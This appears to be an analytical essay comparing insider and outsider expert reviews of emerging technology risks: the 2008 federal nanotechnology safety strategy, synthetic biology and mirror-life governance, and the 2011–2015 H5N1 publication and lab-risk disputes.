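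Early in 2008 the Initiative's working group on health and the environment published a strategy for this research. The group's members came from 18 federal bodies, and its co-chairs worked for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the EPA. The membership was formally mixed, with a workplace safety regulator that did not depend on the success of nanotechnology as well as the field's big funders. But many of the officials who prepared the strategy also chose which research proposals to fund, so they were largely describing their own programmes.

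The group had published a list of 75 research needs in 2006 and cut it to 25 in 2007. The 2008 strategy set an order for addressing the 25 over a decade or more. It also compared them with the projects agencies had funded in fiscal year 2006 to find gaps. The agencies judged that the existing balance of funding supported both basic science and regulatory decisions. They did not want to fill the gaps with money taken from fundamental research.

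The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology gave the strategy a generally favourable review in a letter of July 2008. Its members were mostly technology executives, investors and university leaders. Few worked on nanotechnology, though several came from industries that hoped to profit from it. The Council also had few downstream scientists, whom surveys have found to be more worried about nanotechnology than its developers are. One of its two chairs, John Marburger, was the President's science adviser and director of the White House science office. The agencies later wrote that the holder of that post was "ultimately responsible" for all federal nanotechnology research, so Marburger was helping to review a programme he was responsible for.

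The Initiative's coordination office also asked the National Research Council, the National Academies' research arm, for a review. David Eaton, a toxicologist at the University of Washington, chaired the committee, which included chemists who made nanomaterials, such as Moungi Bawendi of MIT and Vicki Colvin of Rice University, and toxicologists, such as Günter Oberdörster of the University of Rochester. Others came from the chemical industry's trade association and the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaigning group. Another member, the physicist Andrew Maynard, had helped to lead the agencies' working group and later became one of the best-known critics of federal spending on nanotechnology safety. This mixed panel knew far more about toxicology than the President's Council did, but some members had settled views, and those who studied nanomaterial safety stood to gain if the government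 spent more on it.

The committee released its findings in December 2008. In the chapter *Evaluation of the Federal Strategy*, published by the National Academies, it praised the agencies for working together but concluded that their document should not be considered a strategy for risk research. It found no clear goals, no estimate of the money needed and no one accountable for failure.

The two outside bodies reviewed the same document within months of each other, and the better-informed and more independent one was much harsher. That fits the suspicion that insiders judge their own field leniently, but part of the difference arose because the two bodies had different ideas of what the document was for. The agencies had asked the Academies' committee about the choice, priority and timing of the research needs, and about how the strategy compared with others. The committee first decided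 what any research strategy should contain, then judged the document against that list. The agencies objected that they had never meant to write a detailed plan. Neither review was mainly about how dangerous nanomaterials were.

The committee's make-up does not seem to explain the criticism entirely. A manufacturer, a union federation and a consumer group complained about the same omissions, so the omissions were probably real. At the committee's public session, a representative of Consumers Union compared the strategy to a laundry list, and an industrial hygienist from the trade union federation AFL-CIO described a list of projects "cobbled together to look like a strategy". DuPont, which had reason to want nanotechnology to succeed, asked who had the authority to change the plan. A director at the American Chemistry Council told a trade newsletter that the country needed a broad view from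 the top.

### Which projects counted as safety research

The dispute was most bitter over the 2006 projects. The agencies' gap analysis used a list of 246 projects, while the supplement to the President's budget listed only 130 environmental, health and safety projects for the same year. The longer list also included work on instruments and measurement, and on medical uses of nanotechnology.

A laboratory designing a nanoparticle to carry a cancer drug has to test whether the particle poisons patients, so some of its work is safety research. But testing what one particle does when injected provides little help to someone who inhales a different particle in a factory. The Academies' committee thought most of the 246 projects were either this kind of work or research on basic nanoscience or new applications, which was even less relevant to such risks. It called the resulting assessment "highly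 misleading", because a research need could look well covered when hardly anyone was studying the risk.

The agencies answered in the National Nanotechnology Coordination Office's *NNI Response to the National Research Council Review*, dated January 5, 2009. They said that for many medical projects they had counted only the small share of the budget spent on safety tests. They thought it was wrong to call these projects irrelevant, because the FDA would not approve a product without those tests.

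This is a good answer to a charge of inflating the budget, but a weaker one to the committee's main complaint, that the projects provided little information about the needs the agencies had matched them to. GAO had already found a problem even with the stricter accounting. In March 2008 it examined 119 projects that agencies had reported as primarily about safety in 2006, and judged that 22 were not.

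The agencies were clearly right about one figure. Their 2006 total for instruments and measurement was $26.6 million, but the committee's draft had implied that they counted hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of powerful microscopes as safety research.

The committee also suspected that the agencies had based their account of what research was needed on what they were already doing. It wrote that "federal agencies have a vested interest in justifying the applicability of current efforts". It argued that agencies left to themselves ask what research they can do with the staff and equipment they have, and so end up defending their existing work.

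The agencies replied that they had published their research needs in 2006 and their priorities in 2007, long before they had the data on 2006 projects. The dates support them against one committee member's claim at a briefing that the inventory was "shaping the priorities", since an inventory that did not yet exist cannot have determined the list. But programme managers know what their programmes do without an inventory, so existing work could still have influenced the list. The dates also have no bearing on the agencies' later use of the inventory to conclude that the balance of funding was about right. This leaves a weaker suspicion of vested interest, which is plausible but unproven.

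### The rest of the agencies' reply

The National Nanotechnology Coordination Office asked for three other broad corrections. It objected to the finding that the strategy contained no evaluation of the state of the science, and pointed to passages in the 2006 document that discussed the science in all five research categories. The agencies wrote that the committee could call that evaluation poor but not nonexistent. The objection is fair for the 2006 document, but anyone who read only the 2008 strategy would have had trouble learning what scientists already knew. The committee kept its finding.

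The agencies were angrier about the claim that they had written the strategy in a "federal vacuum", with essentially no input from anyone else. They listed several years of workshops, a public meeting in January 2007, two rounds of public comment, and research recommendations from the semiconductor and chemical industries. "Essentially no input" was clearly an exaggeration, and the committee should have dropped it. Its better point was that outsiders had supplied evidence and opinions but had not helped decide the text, which federal officials settled alone.

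The third correction concerned the draft's statement that the President's Council had not commented on the strategy. The agencies cited the July letter, and the National Academies acknowledged it in a footnote to the final version but left out the agencies' requested statement that it was favourable. The committee also corrected the Initiative's start date and noted that the working group had been meeting informally since 2003.

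Some of the agencies' technical objections were also sound. The committee had suggested studying how nanomaterials spread and change in the environment before studying their effects on whole ecosystems, and the agencies could show that their timetable already followed that order. Another objection seems to rest on a mistake. The agencies said the committee had contradicted itself by arguing that research on environmental transport had to come early and then ranking it last. The committee had given its preferred order as a string of numbers, and the agencies matched three of the numbers to the wrong topics. Under the numbering in the committee's report, transport comes second and ecosystem effects come last, which is consistent with its argument.

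The remaining disagreement was over who should be in charge. The Initiative had to both promote American nanotechnology and ensure its safety, and the National Academies committee thought people might see that as a conflict of interest. It recommended separate lines of responsibility, recalling that in 1974 Congress had broken up the Atomic Energy Commission, which both developed and regulated nuclear power. The agencies noticed that the committee had also called the conflict "a false dichotomy", and asked why it would base a major recommendation on one. The committee's wording was careless, but it apparently meant that safety research need not compete with basic research, which is compatible with making different people responsible for each. The agencies had a stronger objection when they said that nobody had asked the committee to redesign the Initiative.

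### Later strategies and later evidence

The agencies acted on much of the criticism without conceding that it was right. They held workshops with outside researchers, companies and campaigners in 2009 and 2010, released a draft for public comment, and published a new strategy in October 2011. It had explicit goals, gave more space to assessing risk, and added a category for data and computer modelling. They updated it in 2024 and kept most of its framework. Neither version gave safety research to a separate body, although another Academies committee repeated that recommendation in 2012.

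Later research supported part of the 2004 panel's caution. In 2008 Craig Poland, Ken Donaldson and colleagues injected carbon nanotubes into the abdominal lining of mice. Long, straight tubes caused inflammation and scarring like those from asbestos, while short or tangled ones did not. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency decided that one type of long, rigid nanotube possibly causes cancer in humans, and that it could not classify the others for lack of evidence. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommends limiting carbon nanotubes in workplace air to one microgram per cubic metre. Particle size also matters for at least one very common material, titanium dioxide, for which the institute recommends a limit eight times stricter for ultrafine particles than for larger ones.

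Other worries have shrunk. European advisers concluded in 2012 that zinc oxide nanoparticles are safe in sunscreen creams because hardly any get through the skin, but they advised against sprays that people might inhale. No published study has tied a human cancer to manufactured nanotubes, but few people worked with them before 2000, and asbestos cancers usually take decades to appear.

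## Synthetic biology, 2006 to 2026: calm outsiders and alarmed insiders

Synthetic biologists apply engineering methods to living things. They design DNA on a computer, have a machine or a company make it, and put it into cells to give them new functions, such as producing a malaria drug in yeast. The same methods can recreate dangerous organisms. In 2005 American government scientists rebuilt the influenza virus that killed tens of millions of people in 1918.

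In synthetic biology, a panel made up mostly of outsiders found little cause for alarm in 2010. In 2024, some of the researchers who had hoped to build a new kind of organism asked that no one build it. This is the opposite of what we would expect if having a stake in a technology makes people play down its dangers.

### The field offers to police itself

In May 2006 more than 300 people, including researchers, officials, lawyers, ethicists and journalists, met in Berkeley, California, for SB2.0, the field's second international conference. The meeting produced a draft statement, OpenWetWare's *Declaration of the Second International Meeting on Synthetic Biology* (2006), which dealt mainly with the risks of made-to-order DNA. A customer could avoid the usual university and government reviews by ordering a dangerous microbe's genes from a company. A survey had found that only five of 12 companies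 systematically checked their orders.

Signatories to the draft would commit to helping develop free screening software and encouraging customers to avoid companies that did not screen. They would also keep discussing governance, "including self-governance", with everyone affected, but the draft included no request for a new law.

Just before the conference, 38 organisations, including Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth, farmers' groups and an international food workers' union, had urged the participants to drop the idea of governing themselves. Their letter, published as Sciences Citoyennes' *An Open Letter from Social Movements and other Civil Society Organizations* (2006), argued that the Asilomar meeting of 1975 had confined discussion to laboratory safety and delayed proper regulation. They thought self-policing had become harder to trust because science had since moved closer to business.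 They wanted compulsory rules and a public debate about who would own and control the technology. Sue Mayer of GeneWatch UK said in the letter's press release, ETC Group's *Global Coalition Sounds the Alarm on Synthetic Biology* (2006), that scientists making new life forms "cannot be allowed to act as judge and jury".

The insiders predicted that DNA synthesis, as companies then practised it, would eventually help someone threaten human health or the environment. But they mostly attributed the danger to other people. Jim Thomas of the ETC Group complained that they worried about "evildoers" and overlooked the chance that they might misjudge their own organisms. Their remedy would also have burdened them little, since companies would do the screening, and those that already screened would gain from a boycott of the rest.

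The draft also included plans for a study of how to govern DNA synthesis. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation paid for the study, which appeared in October 2007 as *Synthetic Genomics: Options for Governance*. Two of its four authors, Michele Garfinkel and Robert Friedman, worked on policy at the J. Craig Venter Institute, whose scientists were trying to build the first synthetic bacterial genome. Another, Drew Endy of MIT, was a leading synthetic biologist and a co-founder of Codon Devices, a company that sold synthetic DNA. Only Gerald Epstein, a security specialist at a Washington think tank, was clearly an outsider.

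The study set out 17 options and compared their costs and likely effects without choosing among them. Some would make companies screen orders or customers, others would register or license DNA-making machines, and the rest would train researchers or widen the work of university safety committees. Several went well beyond the Berkeley draft because they would have needed legislation. The study covered bioterrorism, the safety of laboratory workers, and accidental harm to communities and the environment. It left out ownership, the distribution of benefits and ethical objections to making life, which were much of what the 38 organisations had wanted to discuss.

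### The Presidential Commission of 2010

On May 20, 2010, the Venter Institute announced that its scientists had synthesised a complete bacterial genome and used it to run a cell of another species. President Barack Obama immediately asked the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues to review synthetic biology within six months. The commission published its review as *New Directions* (2010).

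None of the 13 members was a synthetic biologist or an ecologist. The chair, Amy Gutmann, was a political scientist and president of the University of Pennsylvania, and the vice-chair was president of Emory University. Five others worked mainly in law, philosophy or bioethics. The remaining six were a neurologist, a medical school dean, a physician from the Department of Homeland Security, an army HIV researcher, a member from a Parkinson's disease foundation, and Raju Kucherlapati, a Harvard geneticist who came closest to being an insider. The heads of research universities may have had an indirect interest in the field's success, but this was essentially an outside review.

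The members held three public meetings and heard nearly three dozen invited speakers. Wadman's *US report sets ground rules for artificial life* lists ethicists, scientists, policy experts and religious thinkers among the speakers. The public commented in person and in writing.

The commission concluded that synthetic biology was capable of "significant but limited achievements posing limited risks". It reasoned that the Venter team had not created life, because the genome was a variant of a natural one and needed a living cell to work in. It saw no serious risk at that time that amateurs would build completely new organisms. It adopted a principle of "regulatory parsimony", which allows only as much oversight as safety, security, justice and fairness require. It feared that heavier rules would delay useful products and might reduce safety by stopping researchers from developing safeguards.

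They therefore recommended no moratorium, no new agency and no additional federal regulations. Instead they proposed "prudent vigilance", a continuing review of risks led by the White House. They also wanted a risk assessment before anyone released a synthetic organism, with limited exceptions, and ethics training for engineers who had never had to take it. If later reviews found serious unmanaged dangers, they said, the government should consider making oversight compulsory for all researchers, whoever paid for their work.

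The members reached a reassuring conclusion about both the hazard and the rules, but limited it to the field as it then stood. Gutmann (2011), in *The Ethics of Synthetic Biology*, stresses that the conclusion was unanimous and that other bodies should revisit it as the technology advanced.

A coalition of 58 public interest groups from 22 countries called the recommendations "deeply flawed". According to *Bioethics Commission on Synthetic Biology* (Darnovsky, 2010), they objected that the commission had ignored the precautionary principle, reviewed environmental risks inadequately and relied on the industry to regulate itself. They also thought it put too much faith in "suicide genes", which are meant to kill an organism that escapes. The biotechnology industry's trade association welcomed the report.

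The critics included researchers as well as campaigners. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, told Wadman that the report was "very thin gruel". He wanted compulsory local review of all synthetic biology, and national review of the most dangerous work, such as making pathogens. Greg Kaebnick, an ethicist at the Hastings Center, thought the commission had treated the remoteness of some applications as a reason to be confident about their risks.

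Gutmann replied that some commentators had mistaken the conclusions for "a pass on any restraint". The commission had asked for more coordinated oversight, and it had equally firmly rejected both unlimited freedom and a ban lasting until scientists had identified and neutralised every risk. These positions refute the charge that it wanted nothing done. The complaint about suicide genes was also overstated, since the commission had only suggested considering them.

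But few of its critics' arguments depended on a total ban. *The Principles for the Oversight of Synthetic Biology*, a later declaration by Friends of the Earth U.S., the International Center for Technology Assessment and ETC Group, called for a moratorium on the release and commercial use of synthetic organisms but would have allowed contained laboratory research to continue. Gutmann's general case against extreme precaution does not address that narrower demand, or the complaint about environmental expertise.

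### Mirror life

Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth overwhelmingly builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. Mirror life would be an organism made entirely from the opposite forms. Nobody has created one, though chemists make individual mirror molecules and companies are testing some as drugs.

For years synthetic biologists found the idea of mirror organisms attractive. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, and the writer Ed Regis promoted it in their 2012 book *Regenesis*. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts their suggestion that mirror organisms might be safely self-contained because they would not interact with other life. In their declaration, the campaigners warned that nobody understood "mirror biology" well enough to call it a safety measure. The only evidence they gave was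 thalidomide, a drug whose mirror forms have different effects, so they had not foreseen the later argument.

In February 2019 some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects to the National Science Foundation. Mirror bacteria were a favourite. John Glass of the Venter Institute, who attended, told Ornes (2026), in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, that everybody "thought this was cool". He also recalled that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was in the room. The foundation and public funders in China and Germany funded early work.

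The alarm about mirror life started elsewhere. Chemists at Purdue University briefly raised the danger in 1992, but few people followed it up. From 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with a programme on catastrophic biological risks, paid Kevin Esvelt, an MIT genetic engineer who did not work on mirror organisms, to study biosecurity questions that included mirror life. In 2022 he took his worries to David Relman, a Stanford infectious disease specialist, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman asked ecologists, microbiologists and immunologists to find a flaw in the argument, and none did.

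Relman and the chemist Jack Szostak then brought in people who could judge whether anyone could build such a cell, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared the foundation's 2019 grant. Through late 2023 and early 2024, the group invited experts to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence. Glass told Ornes that he began "feeling ill" as the discussions went on. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, at first saw no problem, because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind after considering the earlier stages of an immune response, in which cells must detect an invader before the body can make antibodies.

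In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) in the journal *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. They argued that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules and might therefore miss mirror bacteria. The viruses and predators that normally keep bacteria in check might also be unable to attack them. If such bacteria spread, nobody could recall them, and the scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They thought medicines might protect some people but could never protect whole ecosystems.

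"Confronting risks of mirror life" (2024) called its analysis "necessarily uncertain" and put the ability to create mirror organisms at least a decade away. It still recommended that, unless compelling evidence of safety emerged, nobody should create them, even with built-in safeguards, and funders should refuse to pay for attempts.

### What the signatories gave up

The mixed panel included immunologists, ecologists, plant scientists and biosecurity specialists, but also Glass, Adamala, Church, Endy and Craig Venter. For some members, creating mirror bacteria had been "a long-term aspirational goal". Two were Nobel laureates, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. Nobody outside the field had forced the group to act, and no legislature was threatening a harsher rule.

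The insiders gave up a project that some of them had spent years working towards, along with the grants and prestige it might have brought. That is real evidence that people will sometimes condemn their own work, but they gave up less than it first appears. The goal was distant, and by the signatories' own account chemists could obtain most of the expected benefits in other ways. They recommended no new restrictions on work with mirror molecules for other purposes, and wanted most research on synthetic cells to continue. Condemning one frightening project may help to protect the research that is still permitted. One signatory told Stanford University (2024) that bioengineering had no future without "the routine building of entire cells".

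Members of the group also founded the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a charity that pays for meetings and studies on the risk, and 11 of the signatories sit on its advisory committee. Its backers include the Sloan Foundation and Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. A few of the signatories therefore now have a professional interest in the danger as well as in the technology, though this doesn't make the warning insincere.

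### How other reviewers received the warning

Official bodies mostly accepted it. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* reports that the UK government's chief scientific adviser chaired an expert meeting in January 2025 and that Germany's biosafety commission endorsed the recommendations that September. Ornes reports that UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that the Sloan Foundation and other funders said they would not finance research that would lead to such cells. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that the ability to make mirror life was growing.

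Meetings with a wider range of participants produced more doubt. In September 2025 the National Academies held a two-day workshop, which the fund requested and paid for. *Mirror Image Biology* (National Academies, 2026) records the participants' views without endorsing any. Several said important evidence was missing, and they disagreed about how the immune system would respond to mirror cells and whether those cells could survive outdoors. Alta Charo, a law professor, warned that a moratorium with no criteria for ending it is effectively a prohibition.

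Days later 125 biosafety officers, scientists, ethicists, policy analysts and congressional staff attended a workshop in Washington, in person or online. Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel (2025), in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with “Mirror Life”*, report the results of live polls:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How risky would creating mirror life be? | Extremely 16%, very 18%, moderately 27%, slightly 3%, not at all 0%, don't know 36% |
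| Should research explicitly aimed at creating it be prohibited at this stage? | Yes 27%, no 31%, unsure 42% |
| Should governments already be considering regulation? | Yes 80%, no 6%, unsure 14% |

This audience, most of whom had no stake in mirror biology, was less alarmed and less sure than the researchers who had once wanted to build the organisms. Gillum and colleagues nevertheless list, among the day's points of consensus, that efforts to create self-replicating mirror organisms should not proceed. That is hard to reconcile with a poll in which barely a quarter supported a prohibition, unless people changed their minds during the day or objected more to a formal ban than to not proceeding.

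Few of these reviews were fully independent of the warning. The fund also helped to pay for the Washington workshop, and its head, James Smith, who had signed the Science article, spoke at the National Academies. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a RAND study by Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), lists another signatory, Matthew Nicotra, as a co-author, along with Epstein from the 2007 governance study. The two sponsored workshops did not produce uniform agreement, which counts in their favour, but the endorsements represent fewer separate opinions than their number suggests.

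### The dissenters

David Perrin, a chemist at the University of British Columbia, thinks the danger is much smaller. He says in BBC Science Focus's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. In his view, several common antibiotics should still work, and chemists could make mirror versions of others. He expects mirror organisms to be less of a threat than drug-resistant germs or viruses that jump from animals to people. Perrin found the longer technical report more reasoned than the article in Science, according to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025).

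The signatories cite experiments in which mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies, so the two sides rely partly on different results. Neither set of results shows how a body would respond to a whole living mirror cell. Perrin's point about antibiotics is a good answer to the fear that doctors would be helpless, but it does little to address the risk to wild animals and crops.

Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, objects on other grounds. Zhu told Ornes that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science" and that fear of them should not hold back useful chemistry. In practice, the dispute is about the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machinery cells use to make proteins. Adamala would stop research at that point, but Zhu thinks a mirror ribosome could help produce medicines and is still a long way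 from a living thing. Stopping there would hurt Zhu's own research more than a ban on mirror cells would, so self-interest may play a part, but Zhu also knows the technical obstacles better than almost anyone.

Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas at Austin, puts mirror life at "position 382" on a list of threats to humanity, yet wants more study because so much is unknown. The difficulty of making mirror life is a reason to expect it late, but doesn't indicate how dangerous the organisms would be. A decade's delay would allow time to agree on rules before the organisms exist.

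### Which explanations fit both cases

Material interest explains neither case well. The commissioners had little to lose from a harsher report, while the mirror-life researchers put some of their own interests at risk with theirs. Material interest seems to matter more on details, such as whether to permit mirror ribosomes, where a rule would affect current work.

Selection by a sponsor partly explains the second case. Open Philanthropy was looking for catastrophic risks, and scientists who remained unconvinced were unlikely to have signed the warning. But Glass, Hand and Adamala all started out unworried, so the organisers did not simply collect people who already agreed with them. Obama's commissioners advised him on bioethics in general, and he had not picked them to give a verdict on synthetic biology.

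Expertise in a field is not always enough to judge its hazards. The insiders of 2019 knew more than anyone about building cells but missed the danger of mirror life, because the relevant knowledge belonged to immunologists and ecologists. Mirror life's isolation from other organisms had made it look safe in *Regenesis*, but became the reason for fear once those specialists considered it. This is close to the tunnel vision that critics attribute to narrow panels, but adding outsiders at random would not have fixed it. The 2010 commission was full of outsiders but had nobody whose main work was ecology.

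The difference in remit could also explain both cases. The commissioners asked whether a whole field needed special restrictions at that time, while the mirror-life group asked whether anyone could show that a single future organism would not be a catastrophe. Glass came to opposite views of the same idea when he considered first whether it was worth funding and then whether it could be a disaster. But he had also heard what the immunologists knew in between, so we can't tell how much of his change of mind came from the new question and how much from their expertise.

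Researchers can gather some of the missing evidence without making a mirror cell. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, offers grants for studies of how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and which antibiotics would work. If the results favour Perrin, whether the signatories withdraw their advice will be better evidence of their motives than the warning was.

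## Bird flu experiments, 2011 to 2016: two panels judge the same two papers

David Relman, the physician who helped to start the mirror-life warning, had faced a similar decision in 2011 as a member of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on biological research that someone could misuse. That autumn the board reviewed two unpublished papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but had killed about 60 per cent of those known to have caught it. In the papers, teams led by Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin reported that they had made forms of the virus that could spread between mammals.

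The board advised against publishing the papers in full. Less than two months later, a panel with very different members met at the World Health Organization (WHO), read the same papers and favoured full publication. Few pairs of reviews match so closely in subject and timing.

### Two panels of 22

On December 20, 2011, the US government announced that the board had advised the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the main findings without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The advice was not binding. In an article the following month, 22 members wrote that they had been unanimous, that the potential harm was "of unusually high magnitude", and that their recommendation had no precedent in the life sciences. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the article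 and the WHO's report.

The WHO also invited 22 people, who met in Geneva on February 16 and 17, 2012. It published their names on the opening day, according to *FLU NEWS SCAN* (2012), from the University of Minnesota's CIDRAP news service.

| Main role | US board | WHO meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Led one of the two experiments | 0 | 2 |
| Headed the institute that funded them | 0 | 1 |
| Editor at Science or Nature | 0 | 2 |
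| Other scientist from an influenza or public health virology laboratory | 0 | 11 |
| Biologist or physician mainly in another field | 12 | 1 |
| Biosafety, biodefence or forensics | 4 | 0 |
| Public health leader or government official | 3 | 4 |
| Law, ethics or business | 3 | 1 |

Paul Keim, a geneticist and the board's acting chair, belonged to both panels.

Fouchier and Kawaoka had no vote on the board, and none of the 22 signatories ran an influenza laboratory, so this was close to an outside review. But several members were virologists who worked on other viruses, and Robert Webster, a leading influenza researcher, contributed to the members' article without signing it. A precedent for censoring papers might one day have affected the virologists' own work, but that was a reason to favour publication, so it can't explain why they recommended against it.

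In Geneva, 14 of the 22 panel members had led the experiments, headed the institute that paid for them, or worked in influenza and virology laboratories. One of the 14, Albert Osterhaus, headed Fouchier's institute. The panel was mixed, but insiders held a large majority if everyone from those laboratories counts as one. Some of those laboratory members mainly tracked natural viruses and would have used the results without doing such experiments themselves.

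### The verdict in Geneva

The WHO panel's report called the concerns about safety and misuse "important and valid", and the participants wanted the researchers to extend a pause begun on January 20. The researchers had planned to stop for 60 days, but the pause lasted more than eight months, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*. The two panels disagreed mainly over what to publish. The WHO panel preferred to release everything after officials had explained the work to the public and reviewed its safety.

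Neither Keim nor Anthony Fauci supported full publication, according to CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012). Fauci's institute had funded the experiments, so he might have been expected to defend their publication. He may have been upholding the position of his employer, the US government, which had already accepted the board's advice.

The panels also had different tasks. The US government had asked the board to weigh the risks and benefits of publishing. The WHO told its participants to leave the broader debate aside and find "practical, feasible, ad hoc solutions" for handling the results and the viruses. The board had suggested giving the missing details only to people with a legitimate need for them, but it didn't have to design a system to do this. The participants in Geneva tried to design one and decided that nobody could build it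 in time. Some also pointed out that competent scientists could work out the missing details, because the methods were not new.

The WHO had an interest of its own, because withholding results from the countries that had supplied the viruses could have put a recent agreement at risk. In 2011, after years of negotiation, its member states had agreed to share influenza viruses in return for a share of the benefits. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, told CIDRAP that this agreement and the heavy involvement of scientists both seemed to weight the group against restrictions. He described how much safety is enough as "a values question for society".

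The Geneva panel's membership, its remit and its sponsor's interest all favoured publication, so its conclusion can't show which of the three mattered most. The board's next decision is better evidence of that.

### The board reverses itself

After presenting unpublished data in Geneva and clarifying some points, the authors revised their papers. The board met again on March 29 and 30 to consider the new versions. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further corrections.

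The majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone do harm in the near future. They had heard new evidence about how the virus was evolving in the wild, which made the results look more useful for spotting dangerous strains. They also feared that secrecy would damage international cooperation. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper was still "immediately and directly enabling" for someone who wanted to misuse it. They doubted that the results could do much for existing surveillance, and worried that the people running it might start looking for the wrong mutations.

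One of the six was Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota who directs CIDRAP, a centre that also publishes news. In a letter that leaked in April, he told the NIH that its staff had chosen an agenda and speakers "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) summarises the letter. Osterholm thought officials had wanted a way out of a dilemma more than a careful weighing of risks, but he did not allege a sinister motive.

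His most serious complaint was about the experts who had told the board how easily others could repeat the work. They did the same kind of research as Fouchier and Kawaoka, and the board's decision would affect them too. He also wrote that the board had heard from nobody who fought H5N1 on the front line, and that the classified security briefing was nearly useless. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who had also voted against Fouchier's paper, said the letter raised "very valid points".

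Amy Patterson, the NIH official to whom Osterholm had written, rejected the charge. According to CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), she answered that the board had not reconsidered its old decision, because it had new manuscripts and new data to review. She had sent members the draft agenda on March 21 and found no comment from Osterholm. An official from the Department of Agriculture and the WHO's assistant director-general had covered surveillance, and many members had told her that the security briefing was thorough.

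Patterson was right that the papers had changed, and Osterholm could have objected to the agenda earlier. But Osterholm's silence doesn't show that the agenda was balanced. The NIH, which set it, had paid for both experiments. The WHO's assistant director-general was not a neutral witness, because he had presented the Geneva meeting's conclusions to the press six weeks before. Patterson also answered the complaint about conflicted experts by saying that the board's own members were impartial experts, but few of them could check a technical claim about influenza without relying on people who worked on it.

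The board had much the same members and almost the same remit in March as in December, so neither membership nor remit can explain the reversal. The remaining possible explanations are the revised papers, the new evidence, the choice of speakers, and perhaps pressure from the WHO's verdict. New information was probably decisive for Kawaoka's paper, since even Osterholm voted to publish it. The effects of the speakers and the evidence are harder to separate for Fouchier's paper, because the board learned much of the evidence from the speakers. An organiser who controls the agenda may be able to change a panel's decision without replacing any of its members.

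### One formula, two answers

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new experiments that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. Two supporters of the pause then tried to calculate the danger of an accident. Marc Lipsitch was an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby worked at a health security centre in Baltimore. Neither depended on the experiments, but both had a settled view of them. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, used a standard formula:

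*expected deaths per laboratory-year = chance of a laboratory infection × chance that it spreads widely × deaths if it does*

US laboratories at the second-highest level of containment had reported four infections over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year. In models of an escaped influenza virus, the chance that it would spread widely was 5 to 60 per cent. Past pandemics had infected 24 to 38 per cent of the world's population, which was about 7 billion when Lipsitch and Inglesby wrote. They assumed that the virus would kill 1 to 60 per cent of those infected.

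With these inputs, a year's work in one laboratory has a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of starting a pandemic, and an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths. Lipsitch and Inglesby gave 2 million deaths as the toll of their smallest pandemic, but their inputs yield about 17 million, which is also consistent with the low estimate of 2,000 expected deaths.

Fouchier replied in January 2015 with *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He began with the same infection reports but adjusted them for the precautions at Erasmus. For a laboratory with ten workers, he put the chance of an infection below one in a million per year, and the chance that it would spread at between 1 in 400,000 and 1 in 33,000. Together these imply at most one such escape every 33 billion years. He gave no death toll of his own, though he considered Lipsitch and Inglesby's unrealistic. At his probabilities,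 even a pandemic that killed 1.6 billion people, the most their inputs allow, would add only about one expected death for every 20 years of work.

The two estimates of the chance of a pandemic differ by a factor of about 40 million. This is the product of an approximately 2,000-fold difference in the chance of infection and a 20,000-fold difference in the chance of spread. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, disputed nearly every step.

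| Fouchier's adjustment | Divides the risk by | Lipsitch and Inglesby's reply |
|---|---|---|
| None of the reported infections involved a virus | 4 | Zero cases in 2,044 laboratory-years is still compatible with a rate of about 0.15% a year |
| Ten workers, against an average of 34 people with access | 3.4 | Many people with access may spend little time inside |
| Sealed cabinets, training and work in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
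| Vaccinated staff | 3 | Many workers in the infection record already had such protection |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | The record partly includes this too, and somebody must notice the exposure |
| Infected workers give off less virus | 100 | Probably 5 to 8, if the drugs and vaccine work |
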